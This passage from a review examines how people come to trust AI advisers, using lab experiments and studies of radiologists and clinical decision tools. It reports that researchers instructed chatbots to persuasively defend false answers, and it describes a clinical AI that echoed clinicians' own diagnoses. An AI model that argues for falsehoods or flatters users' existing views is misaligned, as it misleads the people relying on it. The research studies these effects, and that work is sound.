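The choice of the first four questions matters for what the groups without feedback could have learned. In the first two experiments, they were the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the participant felt surest about. The third experiment kept the surest right answer for the end and used the next two, and the fourth chose at random from three of each kind. In all four experiments, the assistant took the participant's side on two of the four questions and opposed them on the other two:

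| Assistant | Agrees on the two right answers | Agrees on the two wrong answers | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Mixed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Unhelpful | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 50% | 0% |

The helpful assistant corrected both of the participant's mistakes, while the unhelpful one repeated both and disputed everything the participant got right. Someone who only counted agreements would have given them the same score. Pescetelli and Yeung's confidence rule wouldn't have distinguished them either if people were about equally sure of their right and wrong answers. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

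Without feedback, people relied on the two assistants equally, as the agreement account predicts. But they would have done the same if they had learned nothing, so the result doesn't favour the agreement account over that explanation. Jones and colleagues recognise that their design may have blocked learning from agreement. To test the agreement account, they would have had to vary how often equally accurate assistants agreed with participants, as Lu and Yin did with predictive models.

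The design also makes an unreliable assistant harder to notice than it would often be in everyday use. If a person is right about nine of every ten things she feels sure of, an assistant that was always wrong would contradict her on nine of them, and she would hardly need feedback to stop using it. In these experiments, such an assistant contradicted participants on only two of the four things they felt sure of. The result applies best to subjects where people's confident beliefs are often mistaken, and it doesn't show that people would overlook a very unreliable assistant in every subject.

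People might also have learned from what the assistant said. Jones and colleagues had predicted that its contradictions, or changes in its style when it lied, would give it away. They contrast their results with those of Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose advisers estimated the years of historical events. An adviser who dates the United States constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer, and a good estimate may help the judge remember the date. A choice between two options gives fewer such clues, and a fluent explanation can make a poor answer sound plausible.

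### Resisting a false claim without learning from it

In the second experiment, without feedback, the helpful assistant won 83% of its disagreements in the first four conversations and the unhelpful one won 53%. The gap was present in the first conversation, before either assistant had a track record, and it didn't grow. People therefore seem to have been responding to whether each claim was true rather than to the assistant's reputation.

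True corrections had a larger advantage over false ones when people were more confident in their answers. Combining conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record couldn't affect the comparison, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident were about equally likely to accept a true or a false correction. People who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true one. Higher confidence mainly made people less likely to give up right answers. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's predicted success rate fell from 82% to 60% against people who were right, but only from 83% to 77% against people who were wrong.

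In the third experiment, another 217 students got a fixed written hint instead of a conversation, which named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. Without feedback, people accepted false hints at least as often as true ones in the first four rounds (32% false, 25% true). In conversation, they accepted true claims much more often than false ones (81% true, 48% false). Discussion seems to have given people a chance to find the weak points in a false argument.

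Yet people who had resisted the unhelpful assistant's false claims followed it just as readily in the fifth conversation as people whose assistant had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Continuing to follow it would also be reasonable for someone who expected even a good assistant to be wrong sometimes. If she had agreed with it twice and resisted it once or twice, she had no proof that she was the one who was right.

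People's ratings showed slightly more learning than their decisions. In the second experiment, they judged that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the others (3.0 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.0 for both the mixed and the unhelpful one). But they hadn't necessarily detected errors. The helpful assistant had persuaded more of them, and people who compare an assistant's answers with their own final answers will think better of one that persuaded them. In the third experiment, without feedback, these estimates no longer differed reliably.

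### Written hints and human advisers

Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, with an overall switch fraction of 17% compared with 42%. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint against their surest right answer if earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. On the preregistered measure, the effect of a good record was not reliably larger for conversations than for hints. These results are consistent with people learning how often a signal has been right, much as they would with a warning light, and with conversation being more persuasive without adding much to that learning.

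The fourth experiment complicates this explanation. Adults recruited online all received feedback, and some had another participant as their adviser instead of a language model. The human advisers had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. A helpful record made a large difference for the model (90% versus 55% for a mixed record) and almost none for the humans (51% versus 45%), although helpful advisers of both kinds had been right four times out of four.

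Participants rated helpful human advisers as having been wrong less often than mixed ones, but not as significantly more reliable. The quality of the advisers' arguments may explain this. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's, and when they defended a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A person who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right may think the adviser was lucky.

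It is less likely that people simply preferred advice from a machine. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisers persuaded participants about equally often whether or not they were taken for AIs (51% and 47%). These advisers were strangers with no special knowledge who often defended answers they hadn't chosen, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people learn to trust a colleague or an expert.

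This experiment also tested whether a good record raises reliance on a model above its starting point. In disagreements, the model persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation, and the helpful model persuaded 90% in the fifth, but the rise wasn't significant. The first-conversation figure came mostly from true claims, which are easier to defend. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, showed a rise from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), though another version of the test was inconclusive (p = 0.10). A good record may well have increased reliance on the model, but only the drop after a mixed record was clear.

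### How far five conversations reach

All five conversations took place in a single session. In the first three experiments, all participants were psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited adults with an average age of 37, but it had no group without feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned more for being right, and participants might have checked the advice more carefully if mistakes had had consequences.

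The assistants also behaved unlike ordinary chatbots, which make most of their mistakes unintentionally and may give way when challenged. These assistants had instructions to hold their position, but still gave way in 4% of conversations, nearly always when defending something false. The rate was 8% in the third experiment, which would have made the unhelpful assistant look less persuasive than one that never gave way. GPT-5 never gave way in the fourth experiment, and newer models may be even harder to catch out in this way.

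The feedback was either complete and authoritative or absent. Most users get something in between, such as a recipe that fails for reasons they can't identify, or a friend who doubts what the chatbot told them. Jones and colleagues don't know whether people can learn from such partial signals.

### Chatbots that are right on some questions and wrong on others

Other experiments from 2026 let people decide when to consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random. For the rest, it gave the tempting wrong answer that many people would have given on their own.

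In the first experiment, 359 people took part without feedback, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

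The 80% overstates how many minds the chatbot changed, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, so these people can't be separated from those the chatbot persuaded. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate of its effect. A chatbot set to be wrong lowered the share of correct answers from 46% to 32%, so people missed about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. These averages include the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

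People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. Similarly, the groups without feedback in the second and third experiments by Jones and colleagues didn't rely less on a model with a worse record. But in this study the chatbot's errors matched people's intuitions, so users who compared its answers with their first thoughts would often have found its errors reassuring.

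In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and an immediate notice of whether their submitted answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave report that this combination improved performance overall, but that people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show the effect of feedback alone.

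Feedback had a more decisive effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where some assistants were right or wrong every time. A chatbot that is right on a random half of the puzzles is harder to learn to use, because even someone who knew its exact accuracy would have to judge each answer on its merits. The notices also covered only the answer people had submitted. The puzzles had open-ended answers, so someone who rejected the chatbot's advice and got the puzzle wrong couldn't tell whether the chatbot had been right.

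Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people with a model that was wrong almost every time. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because online text seldom mentions them. Participants could answer, ask the model, or decline to answer. In the third of five experiments, with 812 people, those who could ask the model did so on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. They got 10% right, compared with 28% for people without the model, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

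People asked the model an average of 5.4 times in six questions, so few can have given up on it partway through. When the researchers paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, people asked slightly less often (4.9 times) and got 17% right, and the payment did not make them significantly more willing to decline to answer. Their high confidence suggests they hadn't noticed how poor the advice was. They had little to check it against, since people knew few of the answers without the model.

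*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of language model users, describes learning as a loop in which a user decides whether to trust the model, acts on its answer, evaluates the result and adjusts her trust, learning more about the model's limitations each time. This should bring her trust closer to the model's accuracy if she can check the result, as participants with feedback could. Otherwise, repeated use may make her more used to the model without making her better at judging it.

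## Studies of professionals and deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers who used a model for an hour or less. Radiologists may use the same diagnostic software for years, and they learned to read scans without it. They seldom find out straight away whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never do. Researchers have watched them at work, tested clinicians on prepared cases, and analyzed records from medical software.

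### Choosing a tool by its match with colleagues

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how a large American hospital decided which AI tools to adopt. From January to November 2019, they observed 23 managers, most of them radiologists who still read scans. They also analyzed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The managers considered five tools. One outlined brain tumors, one estimated a child's skeletal age from an x-ray of the hand, two assessed possible breast cancers, and one sorted chest x-rays by urgency.

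All five tools had impressive published scores. The mammogram tool, for example, scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means that it separates cancers from harmless findings perfectly, and its developers reported that it beat radiologists by 0.11. The managers then tried each tool on the hospital's own scans, and all five disappointed them.

The managers needed correct answers to test a tool against, and for most cases they used the opinions of their own radiologists. For skeletal age they averaged two specialists' estimates, and for brain tumors they used outlines drawn by one senior radiologist. For the breast cancer tools, some answers came from biopsies and three-month follow-ups, but most came from one radiologist's judgment.

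The tests therefore largely measured how often a tool agreed with the user's colleagues, rather than with the user. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose the radiologist who supplies the answers is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question. By the agreement formula, a tool that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would match those answers in only 78% of cases. A tool that made exactly the same errors as the radiologist would match every answer.

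The managers independently came to a similar worry. When they projected one of their own tumor outlines on a screen, they saw that it had patchy areas, and then described quite different ways of drawing it. One specialist in children's imaging admitted, "I have no idea how good we are." Disagreement lowered their confidence in the standard as well as in the tool.

Three of the five tools moved forward anyway. The managers thought their existing methods for tumor outlines and skeletal age were so unreliable that a flawed tool might still help. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read scans, so the managers could tolerate some errors. They held back on the two breast cancer tools, although these were the only ones whose developers had used biopsies or one-year follow-ups as the correct answers. One manager pointed out that a wrong negative result takes at least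 a year to discover, and the hospital's tests hadn't run that long.

### When the tool contradicts a radiologist

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists at the same hospital who already used AI tools. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed an opinion before opening the tool's result, a routine similar to the judge-adviser procedure. The tools showed results without explanations.

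When the tool agreed, radiologists moved on quickly and felt more confident. A chest radiologist who had found no nodules, the small spots that can be early cancer, felt comfortable reporting none once the tool also found none. But she and the tool read the same scan, so both could miss a nodule hidden behind a rib.

Agreement was the exception in all three departments:

| Diagnosis | How often the tool and the radiologist differed | What the radiologist could check | Usual response |
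|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Most cases | Detailed CT images in thin slices, earlier scans | Examined each mark and often changed the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | A large majority | Mammograms and earlier images, in under three minutes per patient | Dismissed the mark after a quick look |
| Skeletal age | About two-thirds | One x-ray and a textbook | Looked again and rarely changed the estimate |

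The task explains some of this disagreement. A tool that searches a scan for abnormal areas can differ from the radiologist at many places. If they agreed at 95% of places and each scan had 20, they would agree on the whole scan 36% of the time. For skeletal age, published studies reported that the tool matched specialists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases. The hospital's radiologists also compared its estimates in years and months with their own, and the two usually differed.

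The breast and skeletal-age departments fit the laboratory pattern, in which people think less of a model that often contradicts them. But radiologists in the lung department valued a tool that usually disagreed with them, and one called it "mission-critical." The radiologists could check its marks by scrolling through neighboring slices to see whether a white spot continued like a blood vessel or stopped like a nodule. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

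Checking of this kind tells a radiologist more than agreement alone would, but less than outcome feedback. She can recognize a nodule she overlooked, but she doesn't learn whether the patient has cancer. Another radiologist said that because the tool occasionally found something real, she always wanted to go back to it. Missing a cancer is so harmful that a few good catches can justify looking at many false alarms, so she could value the tool highly without thinking it was accurate.

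The comparison can't show that being able to check made the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the tool's ability to reduce doubt also mattered, and the three departments differed in both, as well as in the tools they used. Breast radiologists, for example, each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day. The researchers also couldn't tell whether ignoring a tool led to worse treatment, because they lacked full information about patients' later outcomes.

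Radiologists sometimes lacked this feedback too. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a spot that the tool hadn't marked. A week later, a different radiologist read the new images, judged the spot harmless, and noticed that the tool hadn't marked it. The second radiologist saw this evidence in the tool's favor, but the first, who had disagreed with the tool, may not have. The evidence was also another radiologist's opinion, not a confirmed outcome.

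Fieldwork like this records what people do and say when a tool contradicts them, including reasons that a rating scale would miss. It doesn't give a switch fraction, the tools date from 2019, and 40 radiologists at one well-funded teaching hospital may not be typical.

### Clinicians judging prepared cases

In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written descriptions of patients, along with a mock AI system's triage recommendations on how urgently each patient needed care and what kind. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical when the recommendations differed from their own judgment.

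This result extends the effect of agreement to people with relevant training, but it isn't clear evidence of bias. Accepting advice that matches one's own diagnosis requires no change of mind, so some of the higher acceptance is automatic. Bayes' rule also implies that anyone who is right more often than chance should trust advice more when it matches their own judgment. To show bias, an experiment would have to compare the rise in trust with how often the professionals' own diagnoses are right. An immediate reaction to a written case also can't show whether trust would last through months of use.

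Skepticism among experts would be sensible if their own judgment were better. A 2026 experiment on ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, allows a partial check, because the researchers had correct diagnoses for the images. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, and they initially disagreed with it in 499:

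| Clinicians | Initial disagreements | Switched to the AI's diagnosis | Final diagnosis right after rejecting the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 |

Professors switched to the AI's diagnosis least often, but when they rejected it, they were wrong more often than right. In these cases they did no better than senior residents, though both groups did better than junior residents. Clinicians adopted 395 diagnoses from the AI, and 96% of these were right, so most clinicians in this experiment would have done better by switching more often.

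The clinicians also abandoned a correct diagnosis in 33 of the 801 cases where their initial diagnosis matched the AI's. The formula for the agreement fraction assumes that nobody abandons a diagnosis the AI has confirmed, but these exceptions were too few to matter much.

Other systems for clinicians adjust to what the clinician has said, as sycophantic chatbots do. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which an AI gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician did. The researchers compared 29 cases of each kind and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it answered second.

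A clinician who took this overlap as independent confirmation would give it far too much weight. Yet 96% of clinicians in the first group and 97% in the second agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of possible diagnoses. They may have gained confidence for other reasons, such as the AI's comments on each diagnosis, but there is no sign in these figures that they discounted advice that echoed their own diagnoses.

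### Five years of records from one tool

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analyzed the use of a deployed tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. A large American hospital system introduced it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The records run to August 2024 and cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, with a little over half of the scans read after the rollout.

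After the rollout, the tool's results and the radiologists' signed reports compared as follows:

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a clot | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| Tool flags nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists therefore agreed with 84% of the flags and 97% of the negative results. Agreement with negative results would be high even if radiologists ignored the tool, because only about 10% of scans lead to a diagnosis of a clot. A radiologist who diagnosed clots in a random 10% of patients would still match about 90% of the tool's negative results.

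Radiologists relied on the flags more over time. They rejected about 30% in the first year after the rollout and 12% or 13% by the second, and the rate then roughly leveled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have seen that flagged patients usually had clots, or may have grown used to deferring to the tool. They add that the hospital's wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may also have encouraged agreement.

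The typical radiologist saw few flagged cases, which makes it less likely that learning from outcomes is the whole explanation. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the tool flagged about one in nine, or roughly seven a year. Participants usually see more cases than that in a single laboratory session. The busiest 5% read at least 30 scans a month, so they could learn more than five times as fast, and they also count for more in the overall rate. The records link scans to later events such as deaths and treatment, but they don't show which events the radiologist heard about.

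They also don't contain the radiologist's first opinion, which usage logs often lack. The 84% is an agreement fraction, and the agreement rate behind it is unknown. If radiologists' first opinions disagreed with 30% of flags throughout, and they never gave way in the first year, then a rejection rate of 12% means that they later gave way in 60% of disagreements. But their first opinions might have moved closer to the tool's, or the mix of patients and radiologists might have changed. Running the tool on the 54,150 scans from before the rollout would show how often radiologists disagreed with it when they couldn't see its answer.

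Repeat scans provide a little evidence about who was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of the cases where a radiologist had reported a clot despite the tool's negative result, the radiologist and the tool agreed on the next scan that there was no clot. This doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, since treatment may have cleared the clot, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random.

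Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because many radiologists saw only a few flags a year. Years since medical school had no clear relationship with agreement, which gives little support to the idea that more experienced doctors resist a tool more. Women overrode 12% of flags and men 18%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.037).

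### Ratings and overrides

Developers often collect ratings instead. *AI Consult*, an assistant that sends alerts to clinicians during primary-care visits, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating its responses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses and that 94.5% of those ratings were positive. About 13% of ratings were thumbs down in the first two weeks, while the developers were still changing the assistant's instructions, and between 4% and 7% were thumbs down in each later week.

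Steady approval could mean that the assistant is reliable, or that clinicians like it because it agrees with them. A thumbs up is a clinician's opinion at the time of the visit, before the patient has recovered or come back. Clinicians left seven out of eight responses unrated.

Warnings about unsafe prescriptions are an exception because the doctor's first opinion is known. The doctor typically enters an order before seeing the warning, and keeping that order despite the warning counts as an override. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such warnings. Workload and repeated exposure contribute to the fatigue that makes people dismiss alerts, so a high override rate may mean that doctors judged the warnings unhelpful or that they had stopped reading them.

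According to *Learning from Disagreement*, research on overrides has mostly treated each one as an isolated event. The paper proposes using overrides to train the software. In its example, a clinician cares for 200 patients with heart failure and gets new recommendations every day, and the results become visible over weeks or months. Records from such a clinic could show whether reliance changes after good and bad outcomes. The findings might not apply to lending or hiring, where the decision itself prevents more of the outcomes from being observed.
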